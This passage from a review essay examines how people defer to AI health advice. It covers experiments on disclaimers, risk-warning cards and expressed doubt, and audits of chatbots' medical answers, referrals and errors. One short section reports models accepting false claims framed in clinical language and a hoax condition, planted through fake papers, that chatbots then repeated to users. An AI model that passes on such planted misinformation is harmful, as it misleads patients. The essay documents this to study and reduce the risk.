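The radiologists made errors by deferring to bad advice, while many of Bean's participants made errors because the model did not get the information it needed or because they did not use a correct suggestion. Either kind of error could lead the man with the tight chest to take an antacid and go to bed, but a stronger authority cue would affect the two differently. The last column of the table gives predictions, because Bean and colleagues did not vary any cues.

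| Failure | Example | Likely effect of a stronger authority cue |
|---|---|---|
| Following wrong advice | The assistant says it is reflux, and he ignores the tightness he felt on the stairs | More frequent |
| Missing what the answer left out | The answer omits the heart, and he looks no further | Probably more frequent |
| Leaving out a symptom | He never mentions the stairs | Unclear |
| Dropping right advice | The answer lists reflux and angina, and he settles on reflux | Less frequent if the cue supports the warning about angina |

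An authoritative character like "Dr Ellen" might lead some people to disclose more, because the chat feels like a consultation, and others to disclose less, because they assume a doctor would ask about anything important. The health worker in Rajasthan felt able to ask the friend bot about menstruation, which suggests that a sympathetic manner can draw out more than an official one.

When people ignore advice, the position of the cue matters. A brand name or a doctor's portrait applies to the whole answer, so it makes every item on a list more believable and doesn't help users choose between reflux and angina. A prominent instruction to get checked today would help more, if it appeared mainly when warranted. Cues about the source could therefore make people defer more to wrong advice without doing much about the communication failures in Bean's experiment.

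Deference and failed communication can also occur in the same conversation. If the man doesn't mention the stairs, the assistant may reasonably suggest reflux, and he may then follow that advice because it sounds confident. Two of Bean's participants seem to have judged the advice partly by its confident tone, and one said "the AI seemed pretty confident". In such conversations the error rate depends on what the user typed, so a test that gives the assistant a complete description will underestimate the chance of a harmful answer.

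### From trained operators to a patient at home

The classic findings also apply to non-professionals. Skitka's participants were students with a few minutes of practice, and they followed most of the wrong instructions even though they had reliable gauges to check. A patient at home has less to check an answer against. If experience protects people as it did the radiologists, patients should defer more than the least experienced radiologists did, although no radiologist in that study was close to a layperson. Kim's participants adopted wrong answers to hard general questions at high rates, which is consistent with this prediction.

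The cockpit differs from the home in other ways. The students had to steer while they watched the gauges, and Parasuraman and Manzey link complacency to this kind of competition for attention. A patient with one worrying symptom can give it full attention. The simulator's aid also received its information automatically, whereas an assistant depends on what the patient chooses to type. Cockpit research is therefore a better guide to deference than to the communication failures that Bean and colleagues found.

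Bean's trial is closer to the patient's situation, but its participants were paid £2.25 to read about someone else's illness. They had the relevant facts on the page, mixed with irrelevant ones, while a real patient may not know which sensations to report. A real patient also gets new evidence that a written scenario can't provide. If the man takes the antacid and the tightness spreads to his arm an hour later, he may stop believing the assistant and call an ambulance.

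## Experiments on disclaimers, risk warnings and expressed doubt

Suppose the man's assistant suggests reflux in the assured tone it uses for everything. A designer who wants him to be more careful could put a fixed notice on the screen, such as "AI can make mistakes". Another option is a structured warning that explains particular risks, with examples, before he starts. A third is to have the answer itself express doubt, for example by opening with "I'm not sure, but". Unlike a fixed notice, doubt inside the answer can vary from one answer to the next, so it could in principle help him tell good answers from bad ones.

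A warning can lead people to ignore sound advice as well as bad advice, as with the invented product C, so lower trust is not necessarily an improvement. Most of the experiments on notices did not count right and wrong answers separately, so they can't show whether a notice helps.

### Standing notices

In October 2023, researchers in Germany asked 508 adults to imagine that a friend wanted advice on sunscreen containing nanoparticles. Everyone read a chat in which a fictional chatbot, ChatAI, explained what the particles do and whether they are risky. Some participants, chosen at random, also read a notice that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and that its information might be poor. The notice had no significant effect on how trustworthy people found the chatbot or how credible they found its information. It made the chatbot seem slightly less objective, but the difference was smaller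 than the minimum the researchers had decided in advance would matter.

When asked afterwards whether they had read anything about the chatbot's data sources, 55% of participants answered incorrectly. Excluding them from the analysis did not change the result. Poor prominence, in Fogg's sense, therefore can't be the whole explanation, because even people who remembered the notice seem to have given it little weight. However, the smaller sample could have hidden a modest effect. Trust was much more strongly related to people's general attitude to chatbots than to the notice. All of ChatAI's information was correct, so the experiment can't show whether a notice helps people catch mistakes.

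In an earlier experiment, Metzger and colleagues (2024) told some of their 594 participants beforehand that a chatbot might give false information, and varied how authoritative the chatbot sounded. The warning did not affect trust, but the authoritative style raised it. People who trusted the chatbot more were also more persuaded by it. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) misreports this experiment as evidence that disclaimers reduce excessive trust.

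*But it sounded confident* describes an experiment that varied whether a chatbot's medical advice was accurate, whether it sounded confident or tentative, and whether it came with a disclaimer. Accuracy had the largest effect. Participants trusted inaccurate advice less, though they did not always recognise that it was wrong. Tone made little difference because participants tended to hear the chatbot as confident even when the researchers had written it to sound tentative. Readers may not notice a few softening words in otherwise fluent prose. The disclaimer's effect on whether people would seek a second opinion varied by scenario. *Always Check Important Information!* reports three experiments on AI-written science texts, which also found no uniform effect of disclaimers.

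Spoken disclaimers produced the most encouraging result for notices. *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants* (2021) tested voice assistants similar to Siri and Alexa. People who heard a disclaimer were significantly more likely to say they would contact a doctor or other health professional before acting on the advice. This may be partly because listeners can't scroll past a spoken sentence. The experiment also measured a specific intention, which people could form without thinking less of the assistant.

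Interviews from the same study suggest that a disclaimer can also work as an authority cue. One participant liked it because "real companies always have a disclaimer", and several thought it made the assistant seem more professional. Most participants still took it as a reminder not to follow the advice automatically, and one found the advice more credible without it. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) similarly reports that some people took a notice on texts about AI as a sign of honesty. Todkar's evidence is weak and exploratory because it comes from open comments in a survey of 52 people, who rated a disclaimer's influence on them at 3.12 out of 5 even when there was no disclaimer.

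### Cards that explain the risks

Structured warnings require much more effort from the reader than a one-line disclaimer. Zhou and colleagues randomly assigned 500 US adults to five groups. One group of 116 saw only the usual line, "AI can make mistakes", at the bottom of a simulated chat. The other 384 first went through sets of cards, each with the name of a risk, a short explanation, a sample health conversation and a note on what was wrong with the AI's reply. In one example, a user asks how to prepare for having a child with a partner, and the AI assumes the partner is a husband. These participants had to wait five seconds before responding to each card. They then rated its importance and said whether they already knew about the risk. After each set, they wrote a short reflection.

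Two of the four card groups saw a general list of risks from language models, and the other two saw a list specific to health. In each pair, one group's card also explained how language models work, for instance that they generate text from probabilities and often can't trace a statement to its source. All 500 people then viewed the same five conversations, on diabetes, depressed mood, loneliness, arthritis and healthy eating, with replies that ChatGPT had written in January 2026.

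Trust averaged 2.73 out of 5 among people who saw cards and 3.13 among those who saw only the notice. The gap was 0.45 standard deviations (d = −0.45), so the average person who saw the cards trusted AI less than about two-thirds of the notice group did. The trust scale covered beliefs about the AI's competence and honesty, as well as willingness to rely on it, act on its advice and give it personal details such as a phone number. The card group scored lower on every part, so some of the drop may reflect worries about privacy rather than bad advice.

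Cards about health risks lowered trust more than general ones did (d = −0.26), even though both sets used health conversations as examples. Zhou and colleagues conclude that people take a warning more seriously when it concerns the use they have in mind. That is likely, but the two sets came from different published lists of risks, and the health list may have contained more worrying ones. Explaining how the models work lowered trust by a similar amount (d = −0.21), but this result could more easily be due to chance (p = 0.071).

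The researchers also expected the cards to make people more confident in deciding when to use AI for health questions, but confidence averaged 3.85 with cards and 3.97 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants' comments help to explain this result. Many wrote that they should be careful and verify important information, but few said what they would verify or how. One had known that AI could be wrong but had not realised "how convincingly it could be presented as facts".

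A rise in confidence wouldn't necessarily have been good. Among people who saw only the notice, those who knew least about language models trusted them most and were the most confident about when to use them, so becoming less sure may be progress for them. In exploratory tests, the cards brought their trust and confidence closer to those of better-informed people. Confidence rose only among the better informed and fell most among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. The test of AI knowledge had only two questions, so comparisons based on it are rough.

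The cards' effect also varied by use. They shifted people's preferences away from AI and towards ordinary web search for medical questions (d = −0.29) and for help with living with a condition (d = −0.30). They had almost no effect on preferences for emotional companionship (d = −0.07), the only one of the five uses for which people preferred AI to search regardless of what they had seen. If this holds for character bots, a warning about factual errors might not deter many people from using a sympathetic "Dr Ellen".

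Several features of the experiment limit how far its results apply to real products. Every participant saw either a notice or the cards, so the experiment can't show whether "AI can make mistakes" is better than no notice. Zhou and colleagues measured trust in the same session, soon after participants had read and rated a series of AI failures, and some participants may have guessed what result the researchers expected. The drop in trust might also fade within days. Participants rated AI assistants in general, so the experiment didn't test whether trust fell more for wrong answers than for right ones. Few people would go through a set of cards with five-second delays before asking about a symptom such as chest tightness.

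Even people who become suspicious of an AI's output may not act on their suspicion. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a study of 77 people who worked with a language model whose output contained plausible misinformation planted by researchers. Those who relied on the model too much sometimes hesitated over false statements but accepted them anyway.

### "I'm not sure, but"

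There is better evidence on doubt expressed inside the answer, because researchers have tested how it affects people's decisions. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 US adults eight hard yes-or-no medical questions. All participants could search the web, and three of the four groups also saw answers from "AI system A", which the researchers had adapted from real replies by Microsoft's Copilot. Half of the answers were wrong. In one group, half of the answers opened with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". In another, half opened with an impersonal version such as "It's not clear, but it seems". The third group saw answers that expressed no doubt. Some of the same researchers later ran the "Theta" experiment on explanations and links.

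When the AI expressed no doubt, participants gave the same answer as the AI 80.9% of the time. Adding "I'm not sure, but" reduced this to 74.8% and raised the share of correct final answers from 63.9% to 72.8%. An impersonal expression of doubt had weaker effects in the same direction, but these could be due to chance. Participants without the AI did at least as well as the other groups, with 74.2% correct, but the researchers had set up the AI to be wrong half the time.

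The next table shows how often participants' final answers were correct. The analysis was exploratory, with about 90 to 115 people in each group, so small differences mean little.

| What participants saw | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI that never expressed doubt | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| "I'm not sure" group: answers without doubt | 92.2% | 43.6% |
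| "I'm not sure" group: answers with doubt | 89.2% | 52.0% |
| "It's not clear" group: answers without doubt | 94.8% | 32.8% |
| "It's not clear" group: answers with doubt | 83.1% | 48.0% |

The two phrases seem to have worked differently. In the "I'm not sure" group, people caught more wrong answers even when the AI expressed no doubt about them (43.6%, compared with 33.0% in the group that never saw doubt). Seeing the AI express uncertainty a few times may have made them more careful with all its answers. The impersonal phrase helped only with the answers it was attached to, perhaps because readers attributed the doubt to the question instead of the AI. Participants' comments fit this explanation, since 20.7% in the "I'm not sure" group attributed the doubt to the AI's own limitations, compared with 7.4% in the other group.

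A few participants instead thought the AI expressed doubt to avoid liability, to seem more human, or because it had to add a caveat to any medical advice. Someone who reads "I'm not sure" as legal boilerplate has little reason to check that particular answer. The experiment lasted only about 20 minutes, and more people might come to read the phrase that way if an assistant used it every day.

Expressing doubt did not significantly change how competent or honest people thought the AI was, but the phrase "I'm not sure, but" lowered their desire to use it from 3.25 to 2.91 out of 5. A company competing for users therefore has a reason to avoid this phrase, even though it worked best.

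### Doubt about a word, a step or a whole answer

An interface can display the model's uncertainty as a score instead of a phrase. Villavicencio and colleagues tested three such displays with 192 US graduates who did not work in medicine. They answered eight medical questions with help from an AI that was wrong on four of them. One group saw a single uncertainty bar for each answer. Another saw a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score. A third saw individual words shaded red, with darker shades for greater uncertainty. The fourth group saw no scores. The wording of the answers was the same for all four groups.

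None of the displays improved accuracy, which ranged from 61.7% to 65.7% and was highest in the group that saw no scores. Shading individual words increased agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%. The diagram did not affect agreement but reduced checking. People who saw it searched the web for 25% of questions, compared with 34% in the group without scores, and were less likely to open links. One person had not checked because the tool seemed "to summarize all key information". With only 48 people in each group and many comparisons, any one of these results could be due to chance.

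Shading may have this effect because it makes the unshaded words look safe. The scores came from the probability the model gave each word, which measures how predictable the word was in that sentence, and every word of a false sentence can be predictable. Green highlighting seems to have had a similar effect in Li and Aral's search answers.

The quality of the scores may matter as much as their format. The researchers deliberately kept the AI's own estimates, which are often overconfident, to reflect current practice. Kim and colleagues attached expressions of doubt to answers at random in their experiment, so the doubt carried no information about which answers were wrong. It may have helped simply by making people slow down.

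### Showing people what an AI gets wrong

In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) combined an introduction to an AI's weaknesses with scores on each case. The AI looks for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. In the study, 418 UK adults each judged 15 cases. Each case showed a photograph of a mole or other skin mark, a melanoma score, a reliability score, and a map of the areas that had influenced the AI. Participants rated how much they trusted each prediction and estimated its accuracy, with a bonus for the best estimates.

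Beforehand, one group learned the basics without examples. Other groups also saw confident predictions, unconfident ones, or one of each. A final group saw one of each and learned that rotating or blurring a photograph, or changing its brightness, could greatly change the AI's prediction even though the skin was the same.

Learning about the weakness had only a small and inconsistent effect. The group that learned about it differed from the group without examples on some ratings of individual cases, but not on a general questionnaire about trust in the AI once the researchers accounted for how trusting people were to begin with. Whether the examples showed the AI at its most or least confident made no difference. People's trust did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases, which isn't surprising, because they never learned which predictions were right.

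Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than the introduction. The set of cases explained about 31% of the variation in how well calibrated case-by-case trust was, and the introduction added about 3%. But the 31% may partly result from how the researchers measured calibration, which was the distance between a person's trust and the AI's actual performance on that person's set. If everyone gave a rating of 70 out of 100 regardless of which cases they saw, people whose AI was right 70% of the time would look perfectly calibrated and those whose AI was right half the time would not. The set of cases explained only about 6% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves, not much more than the introduction's 5%.

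### How often models express doubt by themselves

In these experiments, researchers controlled when the AI expressed doubt. Language models seldom do so on their own. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that models hedged (used a word or phrase that expresses uncertainty) in 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% compared with 40.2%), but a user who trusted every unhedged answer would still have been misled often.

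The models did no better when a question lacked necessary information. When they answered such questions instead of asking for clarification, only 5.7% of the answers stated an assumption or mentioned what was missing. For example, a user might describe a tight chest without mentioning that it happens when he climbs stairs. The reply "I'm assuming this doesn't happen when you exert yourself" would express doubt and remind him of the fact he left out.

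Asking a model for a confidence score doesn't solve the problem. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a study in which models' stated confidence averaged 94% whatever the quality of their explanations. It also cites evidence that models tend to sound helpful and decisive rather than express uncertainty.

### The cost of doubting good advice

The figures from Kim and colleagues allow a rough estimate of when doubt does more good than harm. Within the "I'm not sure" group, attaching doubt to a wrong answer raised the share of people who got the question right by 8.4 points. Attaching it to a right answer lowered that share by 3.0 points. If e is the proportion of doubted answers that are wrong, doubt helps on balance when

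8.4 × e > 3.0 × (1 − e)

which is true when e is above about 26%. For the impersonal phrase, the gain was 15.2 points and the loss 11.7, so e would have to exceed about 43%. These thresholds are imprecise, and they leave out the extra care that "I'm not sure" seemed to encourage on other answers. But half of the answers in the experiment were wrong, which favoured doubt.

The hedged answers in *Wrong with Confidence* were wrong 64% of the time, so they would pass both tests. The rate was that high partly because the questions were hard, and the models got about 44% of them wrong. Suppose an assistant hedges its right and wrong answers as often as these models did, but gets only 10% of its answers wrong. Then only 20% of its hedged answers would be wrong, and hedging would on balance lead people away from good advice. As assistants become more accurate, they have to get better at telling which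 of their answers are likely to be wrong for hedging to be worthwhile.

This calculation counts all mistakes equally, but in medicine some are worse than others. Doubting "I'm not sure, but this is probably reflux" may lead the man to see a doctor he didn't need, while doubting "I'm not sure, but you may need an ambulance" could kill him. An assistant could reduce this danger by expressing doubt about the reassuring diagnosis and stating any instruction to get help plainly. None of these experiments tested that wording.

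Labels can also shift trust in the wrong direction. Lin and Zhang (2026) showed 433 people true and false science posts with and without an AI label. The label made the true posts seem less credible and, The Debrief reported, made the false ones seem more credible. Results were more hopeful in an experiment where 419 people read genuine answers from a language model and others with errors added. A warning made the false answers seem less accurate without clearly affecting ratings of the genuine ones. Neither experiment measured what people did about their own health.

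Expressing doubt can make people more willing to accept a later change in advice. Mendoza and D'Agostino McGowan (2022), in *Randomized controlled trial*, showed 596 people a hypothetical public health statement, with or without its uncertainties, and then gave them different advice based on newer evidence. Among people who had been less inclined to agree with the final advice, those who had seen the uncertainties had 1.61 times the odds of moving towards it. Among those already inclined to agree, the uncertainties may have had the opposite effect, though that result was not statistically clear. The statements did not come from an AI, but AI assistants also revise their answers when a user adds a symptom. A user may find it easier to accept "this could be your heart" if the assistant's first answer allowed for that possibility.

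### Why keep the notices

*A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025) finds that products now show medical disclaimers much less often than they used to. It argues that disclaimers should be compulsory and should adapt to the question and the severity of the case. Pat Pataranutaporn, one of the researchers behind the study of GPT-3's medical answers, thinks that removing disclaimers makes people worry less about bad advice and use the products more, according to O'Donnell's article *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren’t doctors*. The experiments on written notices provide little evidence that a single line makes people trust a chatbot much less. They don't rule out a small effect, which could matter when hundreds of millions of people see the line and displaying it takes almost no effort.

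Notices can also be worthwhile even if they don't change average trust. Some people don't know that a chatbot can invent facts, and they are entitled to be told. The spoken disclaimers seem to have prompted people to think of calling a doctor, even if they admired the assistant as much as before. But notices are useful to companies too, and Character.AI has cited its own notices in its legal defence. The weak experimental results are a good reason not to treat a notice as proof that a company has protected its users.

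Frequent reminders may also harm some users. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises an opinion paper on laws that require chatbots to keep reminding users that they are not talking to a human. The paper argues that such reminders could deepen the distress of people who are already isolated. It is an argument rather than a trial, and it concerns companion chatbots more than medical advice. It applies most directly to someone who talks to a character bot about an illness because they have nobody else to talk to.

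A notice such as "AI can make mistakes" would probably work better if it also told people what to do. Zhou and colleagues cite a review of 127 papers on frightening messages, which found that such messages worked better when they also explained how to respond to the danger. A notice beside an answer about chest pain could say that tightness during exertion needs a doctor's attention whatever the answer suggests. Someone with that symptom could act on the notice without deciding how far to trust the assistant.

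## Audits of what assistants and search answers tell users

A warning can help only if the product displays it, but in most experiments on warnings the researchers wrote or placed the warnings themselves. To find out what real products display, researchers run audits, in which they send a product a fixed set of questions, record the answers, and score them on points such as accuracy, advice to see a doctor, and source quality.

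An auditor could submit the man's question about his chest a hundred times and count how many answers mention his heart, but that wouldn't show whether he would believe the answer or what he would do about it. In the formula for expected harm, an audit can estimate only the chance of a harmful error, and the estimate depends on the questions. Trick questions produce more errors than everyday ones, and Bean's trial found that models make fewer errors when given complete case descriptions instead of the partial ones people type. Many auditors also query the models through an API (a connection meant for programmers), so they miss whatever the company's own app adds, such as web search or a notice under the text box.

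### Disclaimers inside the answers

Sonali Sharma, Ahmed Alaa and Roxana Daneshjou counted medical disclaimers in AI answers for *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*. They collected 500 questions that people often search for, with 100 each on symptoms and treatment, emergencies, drug safety, mental health and test results. Between February and April 2025, they asked 17 language models every question three times through APIs. They recorded a disclaimer if the answer included an explicit statement such as "I am not qualified to give medical advice".

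Disclaimers appeared in 26.3% of answers from models released in 2022, 12.4% from 2023 models, 7.5% from 2024 models and 0.97% from 2025 models. The decline was less smooth than these averages suggest. The 2022 figure comes from one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Of the nine models from 2024, Gemini 1.5 Flash included a disclaimer in 57.2% of its answers, while the other eight averaged just over 1%. Most developers' models had therefore almost stopped giving disclaimers by 2024. The 2025 figure averages four models, two of which (GPT-4.5 and Grok 3) gave none.

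Disclaimers were not concentrated where a mistake would be most dangerous. GPT-3.5 Turbo included a disclaimer in 80.7% of its answers about mental health, but only 13.7% of those about emergencies and 0.3% of those about drug safety. Across all models, drug safety had the lowest rate, at 2.5%.

Sharma and colleagues also showed models 1,500 mammograms, chest X-rays and photographs of skin, and reported that the share of responses with disclaimers fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 1.05% figure is hard to reconcile with their own results for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which gave disclaimers for 26% to 69% of images, depending on the type. A simple average of the four 2025 models would be about 10%. Models gave more disclaimers for images that showed signs of serious disease, so a disclaimer was some indication of how serious the case was, at least for images.

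The researchers counted only disclaimers inside the answers. Someone using an assistant's own website in 2025 could still have seen "AI can make mistakes" near the text box, even if the answer had no disclaimer.

### Advice to see a professional

A disclaimer such as "I am not a doctor" describes the source, while a referral such as "see your doctor this week" gives the user a next step. Sharma and colleagues deliberately left referrals out of their count, so the fall to 0.97% doesn't mean that assistants have stopped sending people to doctors.

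In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) tested 41 models from eight developers. They wrote 19 short cases, most about a mental disorder such as depression or panic disorder. Each case had three versions, in which a clinician described a patient, a caregiver described a loved one, or a person described themselves. Each version ended with a general request for a recommendation or a question about medication, therapy, procedures or apps. The researchers collected 35,055 answers and had another language model code them.

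By the model's count, 85% of the answers advised consulting a professional and 11% disclaimed medical competence. The 85% may be too high, because in a sample of 200 answers that people also coded, the human coders found referrals in 74% and the model in 85%. The human coders often disagreed about referrals but agreed well about disclaimers.

Referrals appeared in 95% of answers to patients and caregivers and 66% of answers to clinicians. Disclaimers appeared in 14% and 6%, respectively. Disclaimer rates varied widely between models, as this selection shows. Each figure covers 285 answers to people describing their own symptoms.

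| Model | Advised seeing a professional | Disclaimed medical competence |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 99% | 91% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 62% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 93% | 1% |
| Grok 4.6 | 100% | 40% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 28% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 99% | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 0% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 62% | 1% |

Just over half of the 41 models gave a disclaimer in fewer than 2% of their answers, so a few models account for much of the 11% average. That average doesn't show that disclaimers have recovered since 2025, because it covers different models and only mental health, the subject on which GPT-3.5 Turbo had given disclaimers most often.

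Referrals are now so common in these answers that users learn little from them. If 95 answers in 100 recommend a professional, the recommendation can't help someone distinguish a problem that needs attention tonight from one that can wait a month. Flathers and colleagues recorded whether each answer included a referral, but not whether the referral's urgency suited the case.

Caution with patients can also mean telling them less. Lisdexamfetamine is the only drug that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved for binge-eating disorder. When asked only what it would recommend, the model mentioned the drug in 92% of answers to clinicians, 36% to caregivers and 18% to patients. This gap may be partly because the clinicians' questions always named the diagnosis, while the others often gave only symptoms. When patients asked specifically about medication, 79% of answers recommended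 it.

Flathers and colleagues also counted phrases that work as authority cues. About 20% of all answers, and 45% of those about procedures, mentioned the FDA, nearly always beside "approved" or "cleared". Answers about therapy seldom named a regulator or guideline. Instead, 47% called a treatment "evidence-based" and 26% called one the "gold standard". A patient can look up an FDA approval but has nothing specific to check when an answer calls a treatment the "gold standard". The researchers did not test whether each phrase was accurate.

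### Errors in assistants' answers

Two audits published in April 2026 received wide coverage for the high error rates they reported. The first, *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026), tested 21 models on 29 cases from the professional edition of the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. The models ranged from GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash to GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Grok 4. Each case proceeded in stages, from a list of possible conditions (a differential diagnosis) through tests to a final diagnosis and treatment. Medical students scored the answers against the manual's key.

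The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is a chatbot your doctor?* reported that the AIs "got it wrong 80% of the time". That figure applies to the differential diagnosis questions, on which failure rates often exceeded 80%. It depends on strict scoring, under which a model failed a question unless it chose every correct option and no incorrect one. If a question has ten options and a model judges each one correctly 85% of the time, independently of the others, it will fail about 80% of such questions (1 − 0.85¹⁰). Overall accuracy in the audit was between 81% and 90% for every model.

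The combined score that Rao and colleagues introduce makes models look less accurate than they are. They plot a model's accuracy on five kinds of question as the corners of a five-sided chart and measure the area inside. Because area grows with the square of a shape's size, a model with 88% accuracy on every kind of question would score about 0.77. The best model, Grok 4, scored 0.78.

Even so, the models were consistently weakest at differential diagnosis and strongest at final diagnosis, when they had the test results. A person at home is at the differential stage and has no test results to add. The man with the tight chest needs a list of possible causes that includes his heart. Strict scoring overstates the danger if a model failed for listing one extra condition, but not if it failed for leaving out angina. The published failure rate doesn't separate these two mistakes.

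Rao and colleagues also tested the models with web search and any optional reasoning setting turned off, though many users would have had them on. The cases were public, so some models may have seen them in training. No doctors answered the same questions, so the audit can't show whether the models did worse than doctors would have.

The second audit, published in BMJ Open by Nicholas Tiller and colleagues, covered subjects where misinformation is common. In February 2025 the researchers asked each of five chatbots 50 questions, ten each on cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. One was how much raw milk to drink for its health benefits. According to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions "somewhat" or "highly" problematic*, an answer was problematic if it could plausibly lead a layperson to ineffective treatment, or to harm if they followed it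 without professional guidance.

HealthDay's *Chatbots do not perform well for misinformation prone health topics* (2026) reported that two experts rated 49.6% of 250 chatbot answers as problematic, including 19.6% as highly problematic. That 19.6% works out to 49 answers, 40 of which came from open-ended questions, which left the chatbot to compose a list. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on stem cells, athletic performance and nutrition.

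The answers rarely included caveats, and the chatbots refused only two questions. References were 40% complete on average, and no chatbot produced a fully accurate list. These findings support the prediction that both good and bad answers come with a confident tone, and they suggest that both also came with references.

The 49.6% figure is a poor estimate of how often an ordinary user would get a problematic answer. The researchers wrote their questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation, which BMJ Group notes may have overstated the problem. The study also tested old models. PsyPost's *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test returning inaccurate and fabricated advice* lists them as ChatGPT 3.5, Gemini 2.0, Grok 2, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek V3.

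Draelos and colleagues tested chatbots on questions from patients seeking advice and found fewer problems. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* summarises their results for four chatbots, including GPT-4o. The share of problematic answers ranged from 21.6% for Claude to 43.2% for Llama, and the share of unsafe answers from 5% to 13%. Reporting unsafe answers separately gives a better idea of the possible harm.

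### Whether newer models make fewer errors

Errors on plain factual questions are probably rarer now. In the audit by Rao and colleagues, newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company. More recently, *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* tested chatbots, including ChatGPT 5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on a wrist injury. Eight of the 44 answers contained something inaccurate or misleading, but none met the test's definition of potentially harmful advice. Four of the eight came from Gemini and four from Microsoft's Copilot, while ChatGPT and Perplexity had none.

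The test is far too small to show that ChatGPT no longer makes mistakes on the subject. Each chatbot gave only 11 answers, and a chatbot that makes errors in a fifth of its answers would still have about a 9% chance of giving 11 without an error.

Progress seems slower on questions that require judgement about a particular patient. In *Discrepancy between medical knowledge and clinical reasoning*, ChatGPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got every matching question right on a prenatal diagnosis exam, but on case descriptions even the best model was up to 25 percentage points less accurate than the chief physician. *Google's health AI agent tops Gemini but carries safety gaps* (Diaz, 2026) likewise describes a study in Nature in which a specialised Google health agent did better than Gemini on personal health tasks but left safety gaps in 17% of its summaries.

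Invented references were still common in some recent models. In the rosacea comparison, 18% to 50% of ChatGPT-5.2's references and 10% to 58% of DeepSeek-V3.2's did not exist, depending on the questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 70% of the questions. But *Examining Artificial Intelligence Chatbots' Responses in Providing Human Papillomavirus Vaccine Information* found no invented links in answers from four chatbots, which linked to bodies such as the World Health Organization and to peer-reviewed journals.

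Flathers's audit includes some of the newest models tested on health questions, such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. It can't show whether errors have become rarer, because experts disagree about many mental health treatments and the researchers chose not to define right answers.

### False claims in clinical language

Authority cues can influence language models as well as people. In a study in The Lancet Digital Health, researchers inserted made-up medical claims into hospital discharge notes, simulated cases and social media posts, and tested whether models accepted them. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) reported that the 20 models tested accepted false claims more often from realistic discharge notes than from social media conversations.

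*Accessing LLM vulnerability to medical misinformation* also tested the false claims with several kinds of bad argument added. Most of these made models less likely to accept the claim, but appeals to authority made them more likely to. Larger models tended to accept fewer false claims, though with exceptions.

A hoax produced a similar result outside the laboratory. The Inquirer reported that researchers invented an eye condition called "bixonimania" in 2024 and put fake papers about it online. The papers named a university that doesn't exist, and one included the sentence "this entire paper is made up". Within weeks, chatbots were mentioning the condition to users who described their symptoms.

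A mistake can seem more credible after an AI assistant repeats it. Suppose a discharge letter gives the wrong dose and a patient asks an assistant to explain the letter. The assistant may repeat the dose in clear, confident prose, and the patient may take this as a second opinion. But the answer is not independent of the letter, because the letter's clinical format makes the model less likely to object to the dose.

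### Contradictions at the top of Google's results

In *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) ran 1,508 questions about pregnancy and baby care through Google in April 2025. Most came from a public collection of real searches, and the researchers reworded some to test the effect of phrasing. An AI Overview appeared for 84% of the questions. A featured snippet, a passage copied from a single web page and displayed in a box, appeared for about a third.

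Google's two answers appeared together for 322 questions and were inconsistent in 32.3% of these cases. When the researchers compared only the highlighted text, which might be all a hurried reader reads, the answers were inconsistent in 40.7% of cases.

Few of the inconsistencies were direct contradictions. In 1.8% of the pairs, the answers were opposites, for example on whether feta cheese is safe in pregnancy. Feta can carry listeria, which can cause a miscarriage. Another 18.7% gave numbers or times that did not overlap, and 11.8% differed in other ways, such as how serious a risk was or which conditions applied. Questions that began with "when" produced conflicting numbers more than half the time.

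Hu and colleagues measured whether the answers agreed, not whether they were accurate. Two answers can agree and both be wrong, and some differences in numbers may reflect disagreement among experts. An inconsistency may help a careful reader, since it is one of the few signs on the page that an answer needs checking. Readers lose that sign if Google shows only the overview.

The audit also covered referrals, which the researchers call safeguards. Only 11% of overviews and 7% of snippets included advice to consult a health professional. Not every question about babies needs a doctor, and the researchers acknowledge that there is no agreed standard for which ones do. Referrals were more common for yes-or-no questions, such as whether a food is safe, but even there only 13% to 21% of overviews described consulting a professional as necessary or important.

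The results on sources were more favourable to the overviews. Among the websites that Google used most, the researchers classed online shops and social media as low in credibility. These made up 17% of the overviews' sources, compared with 35% of the ordinary results. But adding medium-credibility sources, such as commercial health sites and Wikipedia, brought the total to nearly half of the overviews' sources. The rest were hospitals, health agencies, medical associations and scientific publications.

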